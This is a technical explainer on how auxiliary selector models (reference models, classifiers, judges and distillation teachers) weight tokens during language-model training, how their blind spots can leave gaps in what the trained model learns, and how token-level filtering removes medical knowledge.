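# Auxiliary models that choose what a training run learns from, and the gaps they leave

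## How a second model sets the weight of each part of the training data

Training a language model often involves a second model that determines which parts of the data the first one learns from, and how strongly. Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the fragment that actually came next becomes more probable. In the simplest version, every fragment counts equally. Developers rarely want this, because web pages contain menus and advertising, and a machine-written solution to a math problem may contain nine good steps and a bad one. They use a second model to weight the data because people can't sort billions of words by hand.

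A *selector* is an auxiliary model whose output sets the *training weights*, the numbers that multiply the contribution of each part of the data to an update to the *trained model*. The selector is frozen, meaning that its own parameters do not change during the run. Some selectors are reference models, which supply a comparison score for each word. Others are classifiers that flag unwanted content, or *judges*, which are language models that a developer has prompted or trained to assess another model's output.

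A selector's mistakes can be systematic. A *kind* is a group of inputs or outputs that share a feature the model can recognise, such as questions about states that no longer exist. A selector that is systematically wrong about a kind has a *blind spot* there, and the trained model may develop a *gap*, a systematic failure on the same kind. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the selector's weights affect each training update.

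### Loss, gradient and three ways to train

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its *loss* on that token is −log p. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The *gradient* measures, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. An update moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and a training run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

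In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer collects prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict each response token from the tokens before it. The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a tool for this kind of training, defines the loss as the sum of −log p over the sequence, which weights every token equally.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers and learns from a score, the reward, instead of from examples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one question and scores each one. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer receives this number. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage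 is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Because an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group, developers usually sample many per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains; DeepSeekMath sampled 64.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. The standard method, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023), raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

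### The weighted loss

One formula covers most of this:

loss = −(1/Z) × sum over t of w_t × log p(y_t | earlier tokens)

Here y_t is the token at position t, w_t is its training weight, and Z is a normaliser, usually some count of tokens. As *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) points out, many fine-tuning methods differ only in how they choose w_t, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning sets every weight to 1. In reinforcement learning the advantage A joins the product:

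loss = −(1/Z) × sum over t of w_t × A × log p(y_t | earlier tokens)

This leaves out two of GRPO's safeguards, a clipping rule that limits the gain from changing a token's probability a lot at once and a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this form with w_t set to 1 on the reasoning tokens and 0 on the final answer tokens, where it also turns off the drift penalty. DeepSeekMath had already written supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO as a single gradient with a different coefficient on each token. DPO's coefficients are positive on the better answer and negative on the worse one.

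A selector can set either w_t or A. A classifier that masks tokens sets w_t, while a judge that scores a whole answer sets A, which gives every token in the answer the same weight. Studies of reward judges are therefore relevant to token selection too, although a reward can make a token less likely, whereas a mask can only stop the model from training on it.

The choice of normaliser matters. Suppose a selector masks four tokens in a ten-token response. The losses on the six remaining tokens add up to 3.0, and the losses on the four masked tokens, which are harder to predict, add up to 10.0.

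| Setting | Reported loss | Multiplier on each kept token | Multiplier on each masked token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, Z = 10 | 1.30 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Four masked, Z = 10 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Four masked, Z = 6 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0 |

With Z at 10 the kept tokens pull exactly as hard as before, and the response as a whole matters less. With Z at 6 each kept token pulls two-thirds harder. (The reported loss also drops sharply before the model has learned anything, so loss curves from runs with different masks are not comparable.)

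For this one response, the two gradients point the same way and differ only in length. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of recent gradient size, so a constant factor on every response would largely cancel out. The choice of Z matters more when responses with different masks share a batch. If the batch also contains an unmasked ten-token response and each response has its own Z, 6 and 10, a kept token in the masked response counts 1.67 times as much as a token in the unmasked one. If the two share a Z of 16, all sixteen tokens count the same. So when a selector masks one kind of text heavily, a shared Z reduces that kind's share of the training, while a separate Z for each response preserves the share and divides it among the remaining tokens.

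Software differs in what it divides the weighted loss by. PyTorch's standard *CrossEntropyLoss* by default divides by the summed weights of the tokens it does not ignore, which is the Z = 6 case. *POTracker* (2026), a project on writing power-outage reports, has a switch for this. The code rescales the weights to keep the loss at its usual size when the switch is on, and divides by the number of valid tokens, whatever their weights, when it is off.

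The same choice affects reinforcement learning. GRPO in its original form divides each answer's loss by that answer's length, which skews updates even if the judge makes no errors. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that short correct answers then receive larger updates than long correct ones, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how long wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares this method with DAPO, a variant that divides by the group's total token count. In its runs on a small Qwen model, per-answer averaging coincided with wrong answers that were longer than the right ones.

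### What a weight does to a token

The weight scales the gradient of a token's loss, so at zero that loss contributes nothing to the update. The model still reads the masked token as context for everything that follows. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *ssToken* that masking saves no training time because masked tokens still pass through the model. The gradients of later tokens also run back through the model's processing of the masked passage, so the model is trained to use the passage but not to produce it. If a developer masks a false claim and keeps the paragraph that refutes it, the model learns to respond to the claim without learning to make it.

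*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) proves that giving a token a weight between zero and one produces the same gradient as training towards a blend of the actual next token and the model's current prediction. With a weight of 0.3, the target is 30% the actual token and 70% the model's prediction. With a weight of zero, the target is the model's current prediction, so the model learns nothing from that token.

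A weight below zero lowers the token's probability. Probabilities sum to one, so the other candidates must gain. The immediate push on each candidate's score is proportional to the probability it already has, so a likely alternative gains most. The loss keeps improving as the token's probability approaches zero, so methods that use negative weights need a way to limit this effect. The DPO paper reports that a naive version of its method, without the weight on each pair, can make the model degenerate.

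### Masks from rules and masks from models

A *loss mask* is a set of training weights that are all 0 or 1. Most masks in everyday use involve no selector. When the data consists of prompts and completions, Hugging Face's trainer leaves the prompt out of the loss by default, and for conversations, an option limits the loss to the assistant's messages. To mask a position, the software sets its label to −100, and the loss function ignores that position.

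Text that a tool returns gets the same treatment. When a model learns to use a search engine, its output is interspersed with retrieved documents that it did not write. *PiCA* (2026) sets the weight to 1 on tokens the model generated and 0 on retrieved ones, then divides by the number of unmasked tokens. *Search-R1* (2025) compared training with and without such a mask on two Qwen models and found steadier training and better results with it. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 36.07 over seven question-answering sets with the mask and 34.53 without it. The gain is modest, and scores on two of the seven sets did not change.

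Rule-based masks can also be wrong. The assistant-only option, for example, depends on markers in the conversation template, and some templates lack them. But an engineer can find that fault by printing the mask for a few examples. A selector's mask depends on how the selector interprets the text, and nobody can briefly describe where it will go wrong. It could be right on 95% of all tokens and wrong on nearly every token of one kind.

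*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) sorts tokens into groups and balances the loss across them. The groups can come from a fixed grammar that recognises the form of a citation, a frontier language model that labels each token's role, or a frozen reference model that sorts tokens into bands. Because the training code hardly changes between these options, it is easy to switch from one sort of mask to another without much noticing, even though the errors to expect are very different.

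The designer of a selector must also choose what unit it weighs. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how reinforcement learning assigns credit, distinguishes tokens, segments, turns and whole episodes. Larger units take less work to score but are less precise. An agent's run may last 10 to 100 turns or more, and if the whole run gets one score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct actions after it all get the same penalty. Smaller units need a selector that can tell good steps from bad, such as a process reward model, which is trained to score each step. Zhang warns that these scores remain proxies for a step's real effect until someone calibrates them against what happens when the step changes.

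Weights can be hard or soft. Qin and colleagues keep the top-scoring 60% of response tokens for most of their models and drop the rest. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) keeps every token. It studies a scheme that splits the context into blocks and processes them separately. A frozen teacher computes the loss on each token with full attention and again with the blocks. For Qwen models, the token's weight is 0.1 plus 0.2 times the increase in loss when blocks are used. A token whose loss rises by 2 gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss does not rise gets 0.1. With a minimum weight above zero, a selector's mistake slows the learning of a token but does not stop it.

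Methods also differ in when they set the weights. A classifier can label a corpus once, before training begins, and a developer can then take time to inspect the labels. Other weights exist only during the run. Excess loss, the trained model's loss on a token minus the reference model's, changes with every update even though the reference model is frozen. Qin and colleagues compare the trained model with an earlier version of itself instead of using a separate reference model. The two versions are identical at the start, so the earliest selections are close to random. *PriFT* (2026) cites seven papers from 2026 that derive the weights from the trained model's own current predictions. These methods have no outside selector whose blind spots the trained model could inherit, but the trained model's own blind spots may well affect the selection.

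### Withheld training and wrongful penalties

A selector's errors are either *false rejections*, where it masks, down-weights or penalises good content, or *false acceptances*, where it keeps or rewards bad content. The damage from a false rejection depends heavily on whether the selector sets a mask or a reward.

Masking a passage withholds training on it, so the model's old behaviour stays roughly where it was. The model loses little if it already had the skill being taught, but it never learns a skill that appeared only in the masked passages. Qin and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much is lost when the omissions have no pattern, because they include a *matched random control*, a run that masks the same share of tokens at random. Their smallest Llama model averaged 46.59 over ten benchmarks before fine-tuning, 50.35 after training on all response tokens and 49.82 after training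 on a random 60% of them. Across their four models, random masking never lowered the average by much more than a point compared with training on all response tokens.

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, wrongly rejecting a good answer trains the model away from it. Suppose a model gives four correct answers to a question and the judge rejects two because of their wording. Accurate rewards would all be 1, so every advantage would be zero and the model would not change. The judge's rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 instead make the two rejected answers less likely. The penalty is larger when the error is rare within its group. If all 64 answers are right and the judge rejects one, that answer's advantage is about −7.9, because it is divided by the group's small standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a fix, Dr. GRPO, which omits this division and gives the same answer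 an advantage of −0.98.

A penalty also has no effect if the judge rejects every answer in the group equally, because the advantages are again zero. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models that could also reply "I don't know" for half the reward, so there was always a higher-reward alternative to a rejected answer. Before training with a strict judge, one of their models named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. Afterwards it declined to answer, but when they blocked the words "I don't know", it said Rome again. The penalty had stopped the model from giving the answer without removing the underlying knowledge.

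DPO gives extra weight to pairs that the model appears to rank wrongly, which is a hazard when a judge has labelled a pair the wrong way round. A model that has learned the correct order from other pairs then appears to be making a mistake, and the more strongly it prefers the correct response, the more the update pushes it towards the wrong one.

Penalizing wrong answers can still be useful. DeepSeekMath compared GRPO with a method that samples answers and trains only on the correct ones, without penalizing the wrong ones. GRPO did better on both benchmarks. It also used a trained reward model, while the other method used a correctness rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. But the result is consistent with the view that penalizing bad answers helps when most answers are judged correctly.

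A mask isn't always safe either, even though it sets no weight below zero. Suppose a filter drops a model's correct answers to one kind of question but keeps its "I don't know" replies to the same questions. Training on the remaining data makes "I don't know" more probable, which necessarily makes the correct answers less probable.

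## Reference models and teachers that choose tokens

A developer can choose tokens by comparing two models' losses on them. If a model trained on good text predicts a token easily and the model in training does not, the token is probably worth learning. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a large body of text. Most later papers on token selection build on *Rho-1* or compare their methods with it.

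### Excess loss, step by step

Lin and colleagues first tracked how the loss on individual tokens changed as they trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on OpenWebMath, a collection of about 14 billion tokens from math-related web pages. They measured the loss on a fixed sample of tokens at regular intervals. Only 26% of the tokens became noticeably easier to predict. Another 51% had a low loss throughout, 11% had a high loss throughout, and the remaining 12% got harder. Most of the updates in ordinary training apparently went to tokens that taught the model nothing.

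Their remedy has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on a small set of curated text, then freeze it.
2. Run the reference over the large corpus and record its loss on every token.
3. Train the model on the corpus. At each update, rank the tokens in the batch by excess loss, the trained model's loss minus the reference's, and train only on the top share.

The normaliser counts only the kept tokens.

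The curated math set held half a billion tokens, some written by GPT models and some selected by people. The reference and the trained model started from the same base model. Lin and colleagues kept 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for the larger Mistral-7B. Compared with training on every token of the same corpus, selection raised TinyLlama's average across nine math benchmarks from 21.6 to 38.1 and Mistral's from 55.8 to 66.2. A general-purpose version used a reference trained on 1.9 billion tokens and a corpus of 80 billion, and gained an average of 6.8 points across 15 benchmarks.

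These are large gains, but the comparison runs had no access to the curated text, even indirectly, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from dropping noise and how much from steering the model towards whatever the curated set contains. In another experiment, the researchers trained a reference on OpenWebMath itself, with no curated text, and dropped the tokens that this reference predicted poorly or with high uncertainty. The best version gained 3.3 points over six benchmarks, compared with about 22.6 on the same six with the curated reference. The scoring rules differed too, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from the curated set. The gains were also very uneven. TinyLlama improved by 23.4 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by 1.7 on the science and math questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

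### Three tokens

Suppose the trained model meets three tokens, and the cut between kept and dropped tokens falls at an excess loss of 1.0.

| Token | Trained model's loss | Reference's loss | Excess loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learnable token | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Kept |
| Noise, such as a random string in a forum signature | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 | Dropped |
| A correct word from a subject the reference never learned | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | Dropped |

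Dropping the noise is harmless, but dropping the correct word is a false rejection. Because the two have the same excess loss, any threshold that keeps the word also keeps the noise. A high reference loss can mean that a token is unpredictable or that the reference model lacks the knowledge to predict it, and subtracting the reference loss doesn't separate these cases. If the reference model was trained mostly on math, correct text about pharmacology will get scores similar to those of noise.

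The trained model's loss changes during the run, which complicates this. Lin and colleagues report that the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly in their math runs. Suppose the loss on the pharmacology word rises from 5.0 to 7.0. Its excess loss is now 2.1, so the method selects it again, and training pulls the loss back down towards the reference's 4.9. The method therefore keeps the trained model's loss on a subject from rising very far above the reference's, but it also makes it hard for the loss to fall below the reference's. If the trained model had already learned some pharmacology and had a loss of 2.0 on the word, the excess loss would be −2.9, and the word would be among the last tokens in the batch to be selected.

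The firmness of the ceiling depends on the rest of the batch. The method keeps a fixed share of tokens, so in a batch with few learnable ones the cutoff may fall below 0.1, and the method then keeps both the unfamiliar word and the noise. The model may also learn something about a subject from neighbouring tokens that the method keeps. When the reference and the trained model start from the same base, as in Rho-1's main experiments, the trained model is seldom far ahead of the reference at the start. The risk is greater when a developer uses a small or old reference to guide a more capable model.

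False acceptances happen in the opposite case, when the reference model assigns high probability to something false. If the curated set repeats a wrong constant, the reference may have a loss of 0.5 on it while the model being trained has a loss of 5.0. The excess loss of 4.5 ranks the error above the learnable token in the table.

Lin and colleagues say they have not yet observed adverse effects from the higher loss on unselected tokens. They also fit a curve relating loss to accuracy and find that accuracy fell as the loss on unselected tokens fell. They infer that those tokens may be harmful. But they measured accuracy as the average of two math benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). Knowledge of a subject like pharmacology wouldn't help with these problems, so the fit is weak evidence about whether the model lost something useful elsewhere. They suggest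 reweighting tokens instead of dropping them, combining several references, and training the reference on a broader corpus. All three would probably make blind spots less severe.

### Changing the reference

*Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) adapted Rho-1, a pretraining method, to supervised fine-tuning, using 50,000 examples from five public datasets. Its direct adaptation, called fixed-model cleaning, subtracts the reference model's loss from the base model's loss. Both models are frozen, so the mask is complete before training starts.

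They also ranked tokens across the whole dataset. Their implementation of Rho-1 keeps the same share of tokens from every example, so it keeps too many from poor examples and discards good ones from strong examples. Under a global ranking, some examples lose all their tokens. Global ranking raised the average score on all three of their base models, but it makes a blind spot more dangerous. An example about an unfamiliar subject may lose all its tokens, whereas a quota for each example would keep 60% of them, however low they score.

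Their second method, self-evolving cleaning, replaces the reference as training proceeds. It splits the data into five parts and fine-tunes the base model on all tokens of the first part to get an initial reference. That reference picks tokens from the second part and is then trained on them. The updated reference does the same with the next part, and so on until the last reference becomes the finished model. The selector is therefore frozen only within each round.

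| Base model | All tokens | Random 60% | Rho-1 | Fixed-model cleaning | Self-evolving cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.87 | 49.43 | 51.46 | 51.98 | 53.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.70 | 56.57 | 58.55 | 58.90 | 59.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.12 | 53.64 | 53.60 | 55.20 | 55.00 |

The new methods win on average across seven benchmarks. Pang and colleagues also explain why self-evolving cleaning might fail on some kinds of content. If the first round makes the model worse at something, its choices of tokens there get noisier, and training on those choices makes it worse again, which they describe as the poor getting poorer. In their run on the smallest Llama, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 45.46 to 51.07 over four successive references. MMLU fell from 57.31 to 56.89, 56.43 and finally 56.18, slightly below the 56.29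 the model scored before fine-tuning. The other two models also finished below the MMLU scores they had before fine-tuning. Each of these differences is small enough to be chance, though they are all in the same direction.

Pang and colleagues replaced their usual reference, the small Llama fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The new reference is much stronger on MMLU (68.18 against 56.93) but much weaker on TyDiQA, a set of questions in many different languages (21.63 against 41.20). With fixed-model cleaning, the trained model did not gain from the new reference's strength on MMLU, scoring 56.96 with it and 57.09 with the usual one. But it apparently did pick up the weakness on TyDiQA, where it scored 39.17 with the new reference, 52.60 with the usual one, and 49.60 when it trained on all tokens with no selector.

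A reference that did badly on TyDiQA left the trained model about ten points worse on that benchmark than training without selection would have. It looks as though the reference's weakness caused a gap in what the model learned. But this is only one pair of references, and a chat model can score poorly on TyDiQA because of how it phrases answers, even if it knows the languages. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the stronger reference and their fine-tuning data.

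### Doing without a reference

Qin and colleagues replace the reference model with an earlier state of the model being trained. They score each token by its earlier loss minus its current loss, which favours tokens on which the model has already improved. This removes the limit imposed by a reference model that predicts a subject poorly, but the trained model must start improving on a subject before that subject's tokens score well. If the loss on the pharmacology word was 5.0 before and is 5.0 now, its score is zero, the same as for noise. Token choices are nearly random at the start of the run, so every subject gets some training, but after that the method favours the subjects on which the model improved first.

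Loss makes up only half of the score in ssToken. The other half is the share of a response token's attention that goes to the prompt, measured in one of the model's deeper layers. Attention is how a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Qin and colleagues reason that a token can be persistently hard to predict and still matter for answering the question. The attention half of the score could therefore keep some unfamiliar words in training, if they depend closely on the prompt.

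Averaged over ten benchmarks, ssToken beat training on all tokens by 0.75 to 2.15 points on four models. Reference-based selection did worse in the same experiments. On Qwen2.5-7B, Rho-1 averaged 58.49 and Token Cleaning 58.83, about the same as a random mask (58.72) and below training on all tokens (59.73). Rho-1 still gained about five points on TyDiQA, but it lost about four on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning.

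A simpler option is to keep the tokens that are currently hard for the model being trained. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) ranks tokens by the model's own loss, or by its uncertainty about the next token, and drops the easiest. It also discards the easiest whole sequences after a quick pass through the model's first layers. Of the three tokens above, the loss version ranks noise first at 6.0, the unfamiliar word second at 5.0 and the learnable token third at 4.0. It separates noise from unfamiliar content no better than excess loss does, but it tends to keep both instead of dropping them.

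Bal and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. By their count of arithmetic operations, the method reached a target loss with up to 22.5% less computation at the 350-million size. However, it took more hours than ordinary training because current chips handle scattered tokens inefficiently. The smallest model took 9.9 to 11.7 hours to reach the target, compared with 5.3 hours for ordinary training. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 39.4% and 39.0% for the two versions of the method, and 38.5% for both ordinary training and Rho-1. Rho-1's large gains in math did not reappear in this general setting.

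### A token's value depends on the other choices

All these methods score each token as if the rest of the data stayed in place. In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show why this can fail when a developer shortens prompts and masks responses at the same time. Suppose a prompt states that x = 3, and the response contains the equations x² = 9 and 2y = 10. The fact about x is worth keeping if the training loss covers the first equation, but not if it covers only the second. A selector that picks prompt tokens and response tokens separately may delete x = 3 from the prompt and still train the model to write x² = 9.

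Their method, BRIDGE, scores a response token by whether training on it should reduce the loss on a separate validation set. It passes that score back to the prompt tokens that the response token attends to. It then alternates between prompt and response for four rounds, scoring the tokens on each side given those kept on the other. On MATH, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, BRIDGE beat independent selection by 0.34 points when both sides kept 90% of their tokens, 0.92 at 75% and 1.66 at 50%. The smallest gain is within the variation between repeated runs that the paper reports elsewhere, but the trend makes sense because a selector that drops more tokens will more often drop one that another token relied on.

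The finding also affects estimates of the damage from false rejections. If a corpus explains a concept ten times and the selector masks one explanation at random, the model can probably learn the concept from the other nine, but masking all ten does far more damage.

BRIDGE uses a validation set much as Rho-1 uses a reference model. If the validation set omits a subject, training on a correct passage about that subject may not reduce the validation loss, and BRIDGE then assigns the passage little value.

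### Teachers that score the student's own answers

In *distillation*, a model called the student learns to imitate a stronger model, the teacher. In the *on-policy* version, the student writes an answer, and the frozen teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the methods below, the teacher also helps determine which positions count in training.

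*TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) sorts positions by two quantities. The student's *entropy* is the average of −log p under its own probabilities, which is near zero when the student is sure and high when it is undecided. The *divergence* is the average, under the student's probabilities, of the log of the student's probability divided by the teacher's. It is zero when the two models agree, and it is the loss that distillation reduces. High and low values of each quantity give four quadrants. The table works through an example of each quadrant, assuming only two possible next words, A and B. Its last column belongs to a later method.

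| Position | Student's A / B | Teacher's A / B | Entropy | Divergence | Fisher utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, teacher disagrees | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 5.28 |
| Undecided, teacher agrees | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident, teacher disagrees | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.06 | 4.50 | 0.84 |
| Confident, teacher agrees | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

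Earlier methods often selected tokens by entropy alone, on the theory that a model learns most where its predictions are uncertain. In the table, a confident student has an entropy of 0.06 whether or not the teacher agrees, so a rule based only on entropy treats both positions alike. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that any score that is zero at zero entropy and never falls as entropy rises gives almost no weight to confident errors. In their experiments, confident disagreements made up 3–15% of positions, and confident agreements 40–47%.

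Their fix, Soft-OR, rescales entropy h and divergence d to the range 0 to 1 and scores each position as h + d − h × d. The score is high if either quantity is high and near zero only if both are low.

They tested this on three pairs of models. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were:

| Positions used | Entropy only | Soft-OR |
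|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| 20% | 74.1 | 77.6 |

Training on all positions scored 76.7. Soft-OR helps most when the developer keeps few tokens. Sampling may explain part of the difference, because the entropy runs drew positions at random in proportion to entropy, while the Soft-OR runs took the highest-scoring ones. In a more direct test, Xu and colleagues trained only on positions where the student confidently disagreed with the teacher. Fewer than 10% of the positions gave 76.1, nearly matching the full set. Selecting by divergence alone, at the same budget, did worse than the full set, so the student's confidence is evidently useful for selection too. On a travel-planning benchmark, where one wrong booking can ruin a plan, training on the 20% of positions with the most confident disagreement beat training on all positions, by 12.6 to 11.7 with one teacher and 13.6 to 12.8 with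 another.

Selecting 50% of tokens also cut peak memory for the Qwen3 pair from 72 to about 38 gigabytes, which is a practical reason to use selection even where it doesn't improve accuracy.

### Fisher utility weighting

Sadagopan, Chen and Lingam (2026), in *Token Utility for On-Policy Distillation via Local Trust-Region Optimization*, derive the weight instead of choosing it. They ask how much the loss at a position could fall if the student's predictions there changed by a small, fixed amount. The answer is proportional to the square root of

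s = variance, under the student's probabilities, of log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

They call s the utility and give each position a training weight proportional to the square root of s, scaled so that the weights average 1. Every position with any usable disagreement keeps some weight.

The last column of the table of quadrants gives s for the four examples. The confident disagreement has the highest divergence, at 4.50 against 1.61 for the undecided position. But the undecided position has much higher utility, at 5.28 against 0.84, because a student at 99% has to change its predictions a lot before the loss falls much. At 99.9% the utility would be lower still. Unlike entropy, Fisher weighting detects confident errors, but it gives the most extreme ones fairly little weight.

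In tests on three Qwen3 pairs and seven math benchmarks, the weighting beat uniform weights by 4.0, 3.1 and 1.35 points on average. As a control on the first pair, Sadagopan and colleagues shuffled the computed weights among the positions in each batch. This lowered accuracy over all the problems pooled together by 1.02 points, and they reasonably conclude that the placement of the weights matters. But the full method had beaten uniform weights by 4.6 points on the same measure, so the shuffled weights still beat uniform ones by about 3.6. Most of the gain on this pair seems to have come from having uneven weights at all, rather than from putting the large ones in the right places. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the comparison needs repeating.

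They also compared which positions the rules picked. From an early point in training, entropy, divergence and Soft-OR picked nearly the same top half of positions as Fisher utility, but their choices differed at the top 20%. This fits the MATH-500 results above, in which entropy and Soft-OR were half a point apart at 50% and 3.5 points apart at 20%. A developer who keeps half the tokens can probably use any of these rules.

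### When the teacher is wrong

Xu and colleagues call the confident disagreements overconfident, which assumes that the teacher is right. The numbers would be the same if the student were right and the teacher wrong. Suppose the student correctly puts 99% on A and the teacher wrongly puts 99% on B. Entropy-only selection would most likely skip this position, which would accidentally protect the student from the teacher's error. Soft-OR would select it, and the rule that trains only on confident disagreements would rank it near the top, so both remove that protection in correcting entropy's weakness.

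This is a worse failure than the one in the three-token example, because a teacher with a blind spot supplies wrong targets, and some selection rules then concentrate training on them. A blind spot in a reference model only withholds training on a subject. Sadagopan and colleagues acknowledge that a student may inherit its teacher's errors and biases, but they did not measure this. In competition math, confident students are rarely right when a much stronger teacher disagrees, but that may not hold for recent events or a minority language.

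### What the benchmarks measured

These papers aim to show that selection improves a model overall, and they mostly report averages, which can easily hide gaps. If one kind of question makes up 1% of a test and accuracy on it falls from 60% to zero, the average drops by only 0.6 points. If the selector also adds two points to the average through gains on other questions, it still looks like a clear success.

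The tests were also narrow. The selectors chose tokens for math, and the main Rho-1 results and all of the Fisher weighting results are on math, or on math and closely related science, so poor coverage of other subjects would not have shown up.

Unlike most, Wu and colleagues also tested what else changed when they fine-tuned models on math. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.6 before fine-tuning and 59.2 after training on all tokens. It scored between 51.2 and 55.7 after training with four methods that select response tokens, including Rho-1, Token Cleaning and ssToken, and 54.9 with random selection. On the small Llama the pattern reversed. Training on all tokens cut the score from 28.1 to 18.3, while the four selectors kept it between 27.4 and 29.7 and random selection gave 30.9. Since random selection did about as well as the selectors on both models,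 the differences from training on all tokens probably come from using fewer tokens, not from which tokens the selectors chose.

Pang and colleagues come closest to a breakdown by kind. They tracked seven benchmarks round by round and found that some fell as others rose. But a benchmark such as MMLU mixes dozens of subjects, so a one-point drop could be a slight decline in all of them or a severe one in two. None of the seven papers' main results report what share of each subject's tokens the selector dropped and how the trained model then did on that subject. The data for a first attempt already exist, because MMLU labels every question by subject and the corpus that Bal and colleagues used labels its text by source.

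## Classifiers that mask unwanted tokens

Developers sometimes want a model not to learn a dangerous subject, so they use a classifier to mask everything about it in the training data. They then have to check how the model does on that subject and on related ones, which studies of token selection rarely do. Rathi and Radford (2026) ran such a test in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The eventual targets are skills such as making biological weapons, but the models they could train were too small to show those skills, so they tried to remove medicine instead and keep biology. Their results show how closely the gap in the model's knowledge matches what the classifier masked.

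### Labelling medical tokens

Training a classifier requires labelled examples, and labelling individual tokens by hand is slow. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a *sparse autoencoder*. As a language model processes a token, it represents the token internally as a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features turn out to correspond to something a person can name, such as references to health. The labelling had three steps:

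1. Rathi and Radford took a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One language model described each feature and another judged whether the description was medical. After they dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were far above their average activity (four standard deviations). One feature wasn't enough, because general health features also respond to ordinary biochemistry.
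3. They then added any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. This extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire training corpus would cost too much, so 8.2 million labelled tokens were used to train a far smaller classifier. It combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, with a linear classifier on top. It needs both directions because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing, and the words that show which may come after it.

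On web pages outside its training data, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tokens that are medical, with recall, the share of medical tokens that are flagged. Both are measured against the autoencoder's labels, which Rathi and Radford say have systematic errors. If the feature descriptions miss some kind of medical text, the labels and then the classifier could miss it too, without lowering the F1 score.

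### From the classifier's boundary to the model's

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, either masking the loss on flagged tokens or removing the tokens. Removal masks the loss and also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the token, even as context.

With removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. By the usual rule that computation grows with the square of model size, that unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters. Dropping whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

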